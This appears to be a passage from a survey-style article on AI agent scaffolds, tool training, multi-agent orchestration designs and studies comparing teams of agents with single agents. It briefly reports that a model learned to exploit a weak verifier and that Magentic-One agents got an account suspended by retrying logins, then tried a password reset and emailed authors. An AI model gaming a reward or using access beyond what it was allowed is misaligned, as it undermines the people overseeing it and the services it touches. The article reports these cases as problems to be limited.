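| WALT, GPT-5-mini | 52.9% → 50.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 24.4% → 28.6% |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o | 39.2% → 37.4% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 11.0% → 13.1% |

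The human-made tools helped every model. The model-written tools consistently helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. To check this, Lou and colleagues had different models write WALT's tools for a discussion site. GPT-5 solved 47.4% of the tasks there without tools, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o and 48.2% with tools it had written itself.

The gains from human-made tools look less impressive next to the other scaffolds. GPT-5 scored 52.9% with WALT's browser and no extra tools, compared with 49.9% with Hybrid-Agent's full set of tools, on nearly the same tasks. Hybrid-Agent normally works without screenshots, so its tools may have partly made up for a weaker browser. In WALT and SkillWeaver, removing screenshots lowered GPT-5's scores on both sites tested, even when it had extra tools.

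Extra tools also usually made agents less efficient. Hybrid-Agent had an average of 437 tools per website. Its agents used more tokens and steps with these tools than without them, because they had to find and inspect the right one. Only WALT, with about eight tools per site, finished tasks in fewer steps.

Lou and colleagues recommend tools that perform fixed, reusable operations, such as a search, and let the agent make decisions that depend on the page. SkillWeaver's tools were often designed to complete a whole task, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale, and agents never used many of them. When the team rewrote these tools as plain instructions that the agent could adapt or ignore, GPT-5 did better than with the original tools or no tools. GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way, probably because following written advice takes more judgement than calling a finished program.

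### Training models to use tools

In 2022, developers had to use the scaffold to show a model how to use tools. A ReAct prompt included worked examples of when to search and what to do with the result. Developers have since trained models to make more of these decisions on their own. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a version of its o3 model for web tasks, and used that version in Deep Research, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*.

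In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks with real or simulated tools, and a verifier rewards the attempts that succeed. One common method compares several attempts at the same task. If *r* is an attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average for the group, its advantage is:

*A* = *r* − *r̄*

Suppose two of eight attempts find the right enrolment figure and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. These choices include what to search for, whether to open another page and when to stop. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers need tasks that the model solves only some of the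 time.

Nobody has to label the individual steps, but a lucky guess is then rewarded along with all the steps before it. If the verifier has a weakness, the model can learn to exploit it, as happened with an early version of Gaia2's verifier.

Wang and colleagues trained tool use without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning two small open models on about 7,000 recorded interactions that used code actions. They also suspected that the closed models in their comparison handled JSON fairly well because developers had trained them on it. If so, the best format for a model depends partly on which format it was trained on.

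Training can also tie a model to a scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a system that trains a model through existing scaffolds. The same model gained 0.6 points with Qwen Code, which the model's developer makes, and 22.6 points with Codex. It probably gained less with Qwen Code because it had already learned to work with it.

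A trained model can take over planning, choosing search terms and recovering from errors, but it still needs software to open pages, isolate the programs it runs and stop it when it has used too much time or money.

### How much the scaffold still matters

On programming tasks, a simple scaffold can now do about as well as an elaborate one. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code adds long instructions, automatic compaction, and tools for searching and editing files. Liu and Han compared the two scaffolds on 445 tasks with four models, and the scaffolds' average pass rates differed by only 0.2 points.

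No scaffold was consistently best on the 45 hardest tasks, which were run with seven models and a third scaffold, OpenCode. Particular models still did much better with one scaffold than another. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, although it had done badly with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. With some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much.

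More development does not always improve a scaffold. In one study that Liu and Han cite, 35 consecutive releases of the same scaffold, run with a fixed model, brought no significant gain but nearly doubled token use.

Changing the model often has a larger effect than changing the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that one programming scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. With GPT-4o, published scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds.

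These results come from programming, where an agent can do almost everything from a command line. GAIA also requires agents to work with web pages, images and recordings, so a scaffold has more ways to fail. This may be why Starace found larger differences on GAIA, even among recent models. Scores can also depend on how the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han mention one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test environment and 73.4% with a complete one.

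Weaker models seem to depend more on the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a benchmark with this result, which is consistent with Rai's findings on return descriptions and the gains from model-written tools in *The Tool Illusion*. But a more elaborate scaffold does not always help weaker models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly on GAIA with the scaffold that planned everything in advance. A developer with a strong model can probably start with a simple scaffold and good tools, then add parts only to fix failures found in the logs.

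## How several agents are combined under an orchestrator

A developer can also add another agent. A single agent that searches the web, reads spreadsheets and writes programs has to choose from the tools for all three jobs at every step, and everything it reads goes into the same history. If each job has its own agent, each agent has fewer tools and a shorter history, but the agents then have to pass their findings to each other.

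A multi-agent system is a group of agents, often with different tools, that exchange messages to finish one task. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, define it as a directed graph:

MAS = (*A*, *C*),  *A* = {*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ},  *C* = {*c*ᵢⱼ : 1 ≤ *i*, *j* ≤ *n*}

*A* is the set of agents and *C* is the set of connections between them. The connection *c*ᵢⱼ lets agent *i* pass its output to agent *j*. The agents and connections form a directed graph, so agent *i* may be able to send messages to agent *j* but not receive them from it.

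Agents send each other data, such as the price of a flight, and what Triedman and colleagues call metadata, such as a note that a page needs a password or that a search is half finished. The system uses the metadata to decide which agent acts next.

### Three ways to choose the next agent

AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source software for building multi-agent systems, offers several ways of choosing the next agent. Triedman and colleagues tested three of them.

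In Round-Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order, so five agents form a ring with five connections. No model has to choose which agent goes next, so this layout uses little compute and is predictable, but it suits few tasks. If a task needs three web searches in a row and only one of the five agents can search, the searches happen on turns 1, 6 and 11, and the other agents take the turns in between.

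In Selector, one agent is the orchestrator, which picks the next agent after each report. Each sub-agent connects only to the orchestrator, so four sub-agents need eight connections, one in each direction. The three searches can take place on three consecutive turns. However, the orchestrator has no separate record of the plan, so it has to work out from the conversation what the team has done and what remains.

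The third layout, Magentic-One, connects its agents the same way as Selector and adds a written task record. In this record, the orchestrator lists the information it has, the information it still needs and its plan for getting it. It checks the record before each choice.

In all three layouts, each agent can see part of the history of what the others have thought and done, according to Triedman and colleagues. A sub-agent can therefore be influenced by another one even if the graph shows no direct connection between them.

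### The agents in Magentic-One

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a system that Microsoft built for general tasks on the web and in files. An agent called the Orchestrator directs four others:

- **WebSurfer** controls a browser. It turns each request into a single action, such as a click or a search, then sends back a screenshot and a written description of the page. It can also answer a question about a whole document, so the Orchestrator doesn't have to ask it to scroll down again and again.
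- **FileSurfer** does the same for files, using a viewer that converts them to text and cannot change them.
- **Coder** writes programs and analyses what the other agents have collected. It writes a complete new program each time, even to fix one line of an old one.
- **ComputerTerminal** runs the Coder's programs and reports the output or the error. It contains no language model, so it is an agent in the graph but not in the usual sense of the word.

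Fourney and colleagues compare the arrangement to telephone technical support. The Orchestrator decides what to do but can't operate the browser, so it gives an instruction and relies on the WebSurfer to carry it out and describe the result.

The Orchestrator's four agents divide the work by tool, while many other systems divide it by role, such as planner, researcher and critic. Role-based agents often duplicate each other's tools, since a researcher and a data analyst may both need a browser. Dividing by tool also simplifies the Orchestrator's choice, because it only picks one of the four agents, and that agent then picks from its own short list of actions.

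### Two ledgers and a stall counter

The Orchestrator keeps two records, which Fourney and colleagues call ledgers. It fills in the task ledger before any other agent acts. This ledger lists facts the user supplied, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. The guesses are things the model seems to remember from training. Listing the guesses separately lets the agents fall back on them without treating them as established.

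The Orchestrator then adds a plan that assigns steps to agents. The plan is only a hint, and no agent has to follow it exactly.

The progress ledger is newer at every step. To fill it in, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

A repetition or a lack of progress adds one to a stall counter. When the count exceeds two, the Orchestrator stops giving instructions, considers what went wrong and what it has learned, and rewrites the task ledger and the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again from the new plan.

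In simplified form, the loop is:

```python
facts, guesses = fill_task_ledger(task)
plan = write_plan(task, facts, guesses, team)
transcript = []

while within_limits():
    conversation = []        # all agents start afresh
    stalls = 0
    while within_limits():
        p = answer_five_questions(facts, guesses, plan, conversation)
        if p.complete:
            return final_answer(transcript, facts, guesses)
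        if p.repeating or not p.progress:
            stalls += 1
        if stalls > 2:
            break            # give up on this plan
        report = p.next_agent.act(p.instruction)
        conversation.append(report)
        transcript.append(report)
    facts, guesses, plan = reflect_and_revise(facts, guesses, plan, conversation)

return best_guess(transcript, facts, guesses)
```

When the system reaches its maximum time or number of attempts, the Orchestrator still gives its best guess. This is sensible on GAIA, where a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, but a user might prefer to hear that the search had failed.

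### The astronaut question, step by step

Answering GAIA's question about the NASA picture of two astronauts requires most of these parts. The task is to find which member of the smaller-looking astronaut's group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes, excluding anyone who never went to space.

The Orchestrator starts with the task ledger. The user has supplied the date of the picture, the cut-off date for the flight records and the form of the answer. The team has to look up the two names, the group, its members and their flights, then work out the smallest total. The Orchestrator may also list a likely name from memory as a guess.

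The run below is invented. It includes a difficulty, a table that gives flight times only in whole days, to show what the stall counter does.

| Agent | What it reports | What the Orchestrator records |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | A screenshot of the picture and a caption naming both astronauts | Progress. Next, find the smaller astronaut's group |
| WebSurfer | The name of the group | Progress. Next, list its members |
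| WebSurfer | The members and their missions | Progress. Next, find each member's time in space |
| WebSurfer | A table of times in whole days | No progress, stall count 1. Search for a more exact table |
| WebSurfer | The same table on another site | Repetition, stall count 2. Search once more |
| WebSurfer | The same table again | Repetition, stall count 3. Stop and revise the plan |
| Orchestrator | No report, as it is revising its own notes | The members and missions are now facts. New plan: look up the length of each mission and have the Coder add them up |
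| WebSurfer, over several turns | The length of each mission in hours and minutes | Progress until no mission is missing. Next, write a program |
| Coder | A program that adds up each member's missions, drops anyone who never flew and finds the smallest total | Progress. Next, run the program |
| ComputerTerminal | A surname and a number of minutes | Task complete |

When the Orchestrator revised the plan, the WebSurfer lost the list of members along with the rest of its context. It could continue only because the Orchestrator had written down the names and repeated them in its instructions. If the Orchestrator had left out a member, the WebSurfer would not have looked up that person's flights, and the program would have printed an answer that looked just as complete.

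The first step carries a similar risk. If the WebSurfer names the wrong astronaut as the smaller one, the team could research the wrong group without getting an error message. The Orchestrator could notice the mistake in the screenshot, but in the version of Magentic-One that scored best on GAIA, the model that wrote and revised the plan could read only text, so it had to rely on the description.

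### How Magentic-One did in 2024

Magentic-One correctly answered 32.3% of GAIA's test questions when all its language-model agents used GPT-4o. The score rose to 38.0% when o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did the planning and wrote the code. The best entry on the leaderboard in October 2024, omne v0.1, scored 40.5%. With only 300 questions, its lead over Magentic-One was too small to be statistically significant. Hugging Face's higher score of about 46% came from the validation set.

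Fourney and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One compared better with its rivals on hard tasks than on easy ones, because coordinating a team takes effort that is worthwhile only on long tasks. Their results on AssistantBench fit this explanation, but those on GAIA don't. The better version of Magentic-One was about one point ahead of omne on Level 1 and about four points behind on Levels 2 and 3.

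To find out which parts mattered, the team removed or replaced them one at a time and ran the GPT-4o version on GAIA's validation set. Replacing the Orchestrator with a simple one that only chose the next speaker lowered performance by 31%. Removing a sub-agent lowered it by between 21% and 39%, with the largest drop coming from the FileSurfer. These must be relative drops, since a system that solves about a third of the questions can't lose 39 percentage points.

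The 31% drop is good evidence that the Orchestrator did more than pass messages along, but weaker evidence that the ledgers themselves helped, because the simple version also lacked the plan, the check for repetition and explicit instructions to the other agents. Any one of these could account for most of the difference.

When an agent was missing, the remaining agents sometimes found a workaround. When a task called for running code and the team had no Coder or ComputerTerminal, the FileSurfer read the code and predicted its output. A team without a FileSurfer looked for a PDF viewer on the web.

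The same persistence caused trouble during development. A configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website, and they tried so often that the site suspended the account. They then tried to reset the account's password. In a few other cases, agents tried to get help from people, for example by emailing a textbook's authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or because a person stopped them. A system that tries other methods whenever it is blocked needs clear limits on which methods it may use.

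Magentic-One typically made dozens of model calls, and a task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. Its team was also fixed, so agents that a task didn't need could distract the Orchestrator, and the team could lack skills that the task did need. Fourney and colleagues suggested letting the team change with the task, as later designs do.

### Sub-agents that work in parallel

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a design in which the orchestrator creates sub-agents as it needs them. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off the context at 200,000 tokens and could remove the plan. It then typically starts three to five sub-agents at once.

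Each sub-agent has its own context and runs its own searches. It might read 50 pages and return a paragraph. The lead agent reads what the sub-agents return and decides whether to create more of them or finish. A separate agent then finds the passage in the documents that supports each claim in the report and adds the citations.

In the astronaut question, this design would not speed up the first three steps, because each depends on the one before. But once the lead agent has the list of members, it can have each sub-agent look up one member's flight record. Anthropic found that running sub-agents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

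A sub-agent with its own context starts with only the information the lead agent gives it. At first, Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its part of the work.

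Early versions also misjudged how many sub-agents a question needed, sometimes creating 50 for a simple one. Anthropic added rules to the prompt to correct this. Under these rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may need two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten sub-agents.

The lead agent had to wait for every sub-agent in a batch to finish before it could continue. While it waited, it could not correct a sub-agent that had gone off course, the sub-agents could not coordinate with each other, and a single slow search held up the whole system. Letting the lead agent continue without waiting would remove the delay, but the lead agent would then have to combine results that arrive at different times and may be based on instructions it has since changed.

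### Training a model to direct sub-agents

Anthropic shaped its lead agent's behaviour mainly through prompts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained a model to act as the lead agent. Its *Kimi K2.5*, published in January 2026, introduced an "agent swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents, with no predefined roles, that can make up to 1,500 tool calls between them.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that has the usual search, browser and code tools, plus one tool that creates a sub-agent and another that assigns it a task. To create a sub-agent, the orchestrator writes a name and a prompt describing its role. The sub-agent returns a single message when it finishes its task.

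Moonshot trains the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and leaves the sub-agents unchanged. Training them all together would make it hard to know which agent deserved the reward, because a team can reach the right answer even though one sub-agent made a mistake, or fail even though most did well. This training can teach the orchestrator to divide work sensibly and give better instructions, but it does not make the sub-agents' reports more accurate.

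The reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁*r*_parallel + λ₂*r*_finish + *r*_perf

The last term, *r*_perf, measures the quality of the final result. A model trained on that alone may learn to do everything itself, so *r*_parallel rewards it for creating sub-agents. But the model could then collect rewards by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. To discourage this, *r*_finish rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only *r*_perf remains.

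Moonshot also limits the time a run can take, which it measures in critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (*S*_main(*t*) + maxᵢ *S*_sub,ᵢ(*t*))

The number of critical steps at each stage *t* is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If an astronaut group has ten members and looking up each one's flights takes six steps, a single agent needs 60 steps. An orchestrator that starts ten sub-agents in one step needs 1 + 6 = 7 critical steps, although the team as a whole takes 61. If one member's records are hard to find and take 20 steps, the count rises to 21, even though the other nine sub-agents finish early. More sub-agents would help only if they could take over part of the slow search.

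On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting a lot of information from many sources, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The speedup was largest at the highest quality levels.

The report also describes a task with 32 videos containing a total of 24 hours of play in the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The user wanted a web page showing a timeline and the moments when the player reached a new level. The orchestrator created one sub-agent per video, and each saved its findings in a file. The orchestrator read all 32 files, created nine more sub-agents to cut short clips, and built the page.

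The swarm was less spontaneous than its description suggests. In its reasoning, the orchestrator referred to a file with instructions to use parallel sub-agents for large videos. It still had to write the assignments and combine the results, but it didn't have to figure out that the work could be divided.

According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, Kimi K2.6 raised the limit to 300 sub-agents in April 2026, and the newer Kimi K3 now runs the swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found no company in its sample other than Moonshot that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. It also notes that Moonshot has not released enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

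### Orchestration built into the model's service

OpenAI now offers orchestration as part of its service, so developers do not have to build it themselves. It reports that it trained GPT-5.6 end-to-end with features including "native multi-agent orchestration". OpenAI says the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT works the same way, with a main agent that delegates to parallel sub-agents and combines their results.

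OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a main agent that can create a tree of sub-agents, all with the same model and tools, whereas each agent in Magentic-One has its own tools. If the tree has more than one layer, the main agent may receive a summary of other agents' summaries, which is one more step removed from the original web page.

With GPT-6 Astra, the main agent has tools to create sub-agents, send them messages, wait for them and interrupt them. These tools let it correct a sub-agent before the sub-agent finishes, which Anthropic's lead agent could not do in 2025. OpenAI still advises developers to leave short tasks and steps that depend on each other to the main agent, and warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

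In all these newer designs, the orchestrator adds an agent and its connections to the graph whenever it creates a sub-agent during the run, so *A* and *C* change from step to step. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as having this changing graph, a single orchestrator, and sub-agents that can work at the same time. A developer can inspect Magentic-One's five agents before a task starts, but can inspect a swarm's members only after they are created.

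### Messages between agents with different owners

So far, one developer has controlled all the agents in a system. But a user's assistant might also have to deal with an airline's agent, which runs on the airline's computers with a different model and private instructions. Some of Gaia2's altered scenarios imitate this by replacing the phone's apps with agents.

The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, gives such agents a common format for messages. The airline publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what its agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. To change a flight, the exchange could go like this:

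1. The user's assistant reads the card and sends a request in ordinary language, with the booking number.
2. The airline's agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and marks it as in progress.
3. It finds two possible flights, marks the task as needing input and asks which one the user prefers.
4. The assistant asks the user and sends the reply under the same identifier.
5. The airline's agent changes the booking, marks the task as completed and returns the new ticket.

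Neither side has to reveal its prompts, tools or memory. This protects the airline's systems and lets each owner change its agent without telling the other. But the assistant can't inspect the steps the airline's agent took before reporting "completed", whereas an orchestrator could in principle inspect its own sub-agents' logs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, mainly connects agents to tools. A program called an MCP server lists the available tools, describing each one and the arguments it takes. If the airline offered its booking database this way, the user's assistant would have to search for flights, compare them and make the change itself, one tool call at a time. With Agent2Agent, the assistant hands over the request and the airline's agent chooses the steps. The two protocols can work together. For example, the airline's agent might use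 MCP to reach the database.

The boundary between tools and agents is not strict, because a developer can put an agent behind a tool. Kimi's orchestrator assigns work through an ordinary tool call, and the result is a message from another agent. The protocol matters less than whether the software at the other end performs a fixed operation or makes its own decisions.

Both protocols depend on descriptions that someone else may have written. Anthropic found that the quality of MCP tool descriptions varied widely and that a bad one could lead an agent to take the wrong approach. It built an agent that tested a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. An assistant choosing between agent cards has the same problem, but it can't safely test an airline's agent dozens of times if each attempt might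 change a real booking.

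## When several agents do better than one, and how they fail

A user's assistant may have to work with an airline's agent, but a developer who builds the whole system can choose between one agent and several. With several, each agent has a shorter history and fewer tools, the agents can search at the same time, and one can check another's work. If two agents each get a question wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time.

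An agent that receives another agent's report has only the information in that report, and every message uses tokens to write and to read. Mistakes can also spread between agents. If two agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time, but this may rise to 20% if the second relies on the first one's report. A better model may also soon be able to do alone the tasks that teams of agents do today.

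### A large gain with a larger budget

Anthropic compared its multi-agent research system with a single agent on an internal set of research questions. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

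The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The comparison is good evidence that the team could use a large number of tokens productively, but it doesn't show how Opus 4 would have done alone with four times the tokens.

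Better models can also replace some of this extra token use. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget. By 2026, the advantage of using several agents on BrowseComp was small, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected scores with one agent and with several were less than three points apart.

### Gains on parallel tasks, losses on sequential ones

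Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. All systems had the same prompts and tools, and each agent in a team got fewer steps so that the maximum total stayed the same.

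In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, while the agents in decentralised teams debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let sub-agents message each other. The table shows average success rates.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best of the four teams |
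|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1%, centralised |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in fixed documents) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7%, decentralised |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4%, decentralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1%, hybrid |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0%, independent |
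| PlanCraft (crafting in *Minecraft*) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6%, hybrid |

The last column overstates how well the teams did, because it shows the best of four, chosen after the results were known. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also had only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences on them mean little. But the gain on Finance Agent and the loss on PlanCraft are far too large to explain this way.

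Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. Crafting an item in PlanCraft often takes three steps, each dependent on the one before: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up steps that the team needed for the task.

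The token budgets were less equal than the design suggests. Across all the benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens, compared with 67.7 for single agents, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. This makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gain on Finance Agent somewhat less so.

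Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is 0.040 when the single agent's score is average and falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation above that. The effect reaches zero at 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above the average, or a score of about 45%.

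That number is less reliable than it looks, because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the 0.236 loses its significance once the analysis allows for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. The effect that remains significant is that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, which would be true whether or not teams helped. The rule predicted the direction of the difference in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but these were the combinations with 20 tasks each.

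### How far errors grow in a team

Kim and colleagues report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised ones, 5.1 in hybrid ones and 4.4 in centralised ones. It would be easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but the factor estimates, from the tokens in each trajectory, how much extra work coordination failures cause. To compare wrong answers, they define another factor from the success rates *P*:

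*A* = (1 − *P*_team) / (1 − *P*_single)

Single agents succeeded on average 46.6% of the time and independent teams 37.0%, so independent teams failed about 18% more often (*A* = 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18). Centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, failed about as often as single agents (*A* of about 1.01).

Checking seems to catch some mistakes. In the three kinds of team whose agents could check each other's work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%. The reduction was largest on Finance Agent, at 31.4%, probably because figures are easier to check than most other claims. In independent teams, errors rose by 4.6%. But overall success rates were no better with an orchestrator than with a single agent, so the drawbacks of coordination must have roughly offset the benefit of checking.

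### Comparisons with equal budgets

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that a team should be compared with the best single agent that has the same total budget, and that each message should count twice, once for the agent that writes it and once for the agent that reads it. Suppose five agents work in a chain. Each uses 2,000 tokens on its own work, and four messages of 500 tokens pass between them. The total is 5 × 2,000 + 2 × 4 × 500 = 14,000 tokens, so the team should be compared with a single agent that has 14,000 tokens, not 2,000.

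A fair comparison of single-agent and multi-agent systems also has to use the same tasks for both. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but only because the single agents had the type of task that uses the most tokens.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* a message that another agent writes from *C*. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives:

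*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much information one variable carries about another. A message that summarizes *C* can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An agent that sees *C* could write the message itself and then do whatever the message's reader would have done, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the reader's.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses everything in its context perfectly. It also assumes that the team has no information beyond *C*, which is often false for web research, where five sub-agents can read more pages than fit in one context. The inequality therefore applies best to tasks where all the evidence fits comfortably in one context.

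Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on text questions that need several linked facts, using four models and no tools. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000, the gap was 0.3 points. Teams scored higher at the smallest limit, 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully.

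Some answers got lost between agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Single agents sometimes dropped a correct answer too, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

A chain of agents did clearly better than a single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the text's tokens, chosen at random, with others. At 30%, the single agent still led. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same subject. A somewhat cluttered context is therefore not enough reason to add agents, at least on questions like these.

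Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found much larger losses on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The researchers registered their plan in advance and limited the team to writing four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

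The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and type of business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 points lower. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, success fell from 91.3% to 10.7%. About three-quarters of the total loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens.

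Yang and Shi also removed the limit for the three combinations where the single agent was weakest. The team then matched the single agent in only one of them, telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so. Removing the limit made no clear difference with GPT-5 nano, where the team still tied on airline tasks and still lost on telecom tasks, by 10 points. In both telecom combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the range where Kim's rule predicts that a team should help.

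The team was seriously handicapped, however, because its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools and often ordered changes using tools or arguments that did not exist. The database agent carried out only about 25% of the orders exactly as written. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share to 13 out of 18, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the fix. The result is therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

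Yang and Shi's results give a reason to doubt that adding an adviser makes a system safer. The agent with an adviser made a wrongful change to the database in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adviser could only answer questions. An adviser that could veto changes might do better, but they did not test one.

### Replacing apps with agents in Gaia2

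Gaia2 tests delegation more directly. In 160 altered scenarios, it replaces apps with agents. Each "app-agent" carries out the main agent's requests and reports back. The same model normally runs all the agents.

The table compares scores on these scenarios with the average over Gaia2's five main abilities. The comparison is rough because the altered scenarios come from only a fifth of the original ones.

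| Model | Average with direct access to apps | With app-agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2% | 17.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3% | 9.2% |

The strongest model lost the most, perhaps partly because the simulated clock keeps running while agents think. GPT-5 did better with app-agents when set to reason less, scoring 24.6%.

Delegation seemed to help the weak model, Llama 4 Maverick. As Froger and colleagues replaced more of the apps with agents, it made fewer errors per tool call and gained more from repeated attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet's performance per token did not improve. This may be because a weak model benefits from a small, well-defined job, while a strong one can already handle all the apps and only loses information by asking other agents to use them.

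An all-Llama team scored 8.5%, an all-Claude team scored 29.3%, and the two mixed teams scored 16.2% and 18.3%. The paper's text and table disagree about which mixed team had Claude in charge. Kim and colleagues found on BrowseComp-Plus that strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator, so using cheap sub-agents to save money may hurt performance more than using a cheap orchestrator.

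### Classifying what went wrong

Success rates don't show whether a team failed because of its messages or for some other reason, so researchers often use MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts developed it by studying five open-source systems on 150 tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven systems. Kim and colleagues report that agreement between the annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.88.

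MAST has three categories, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each:

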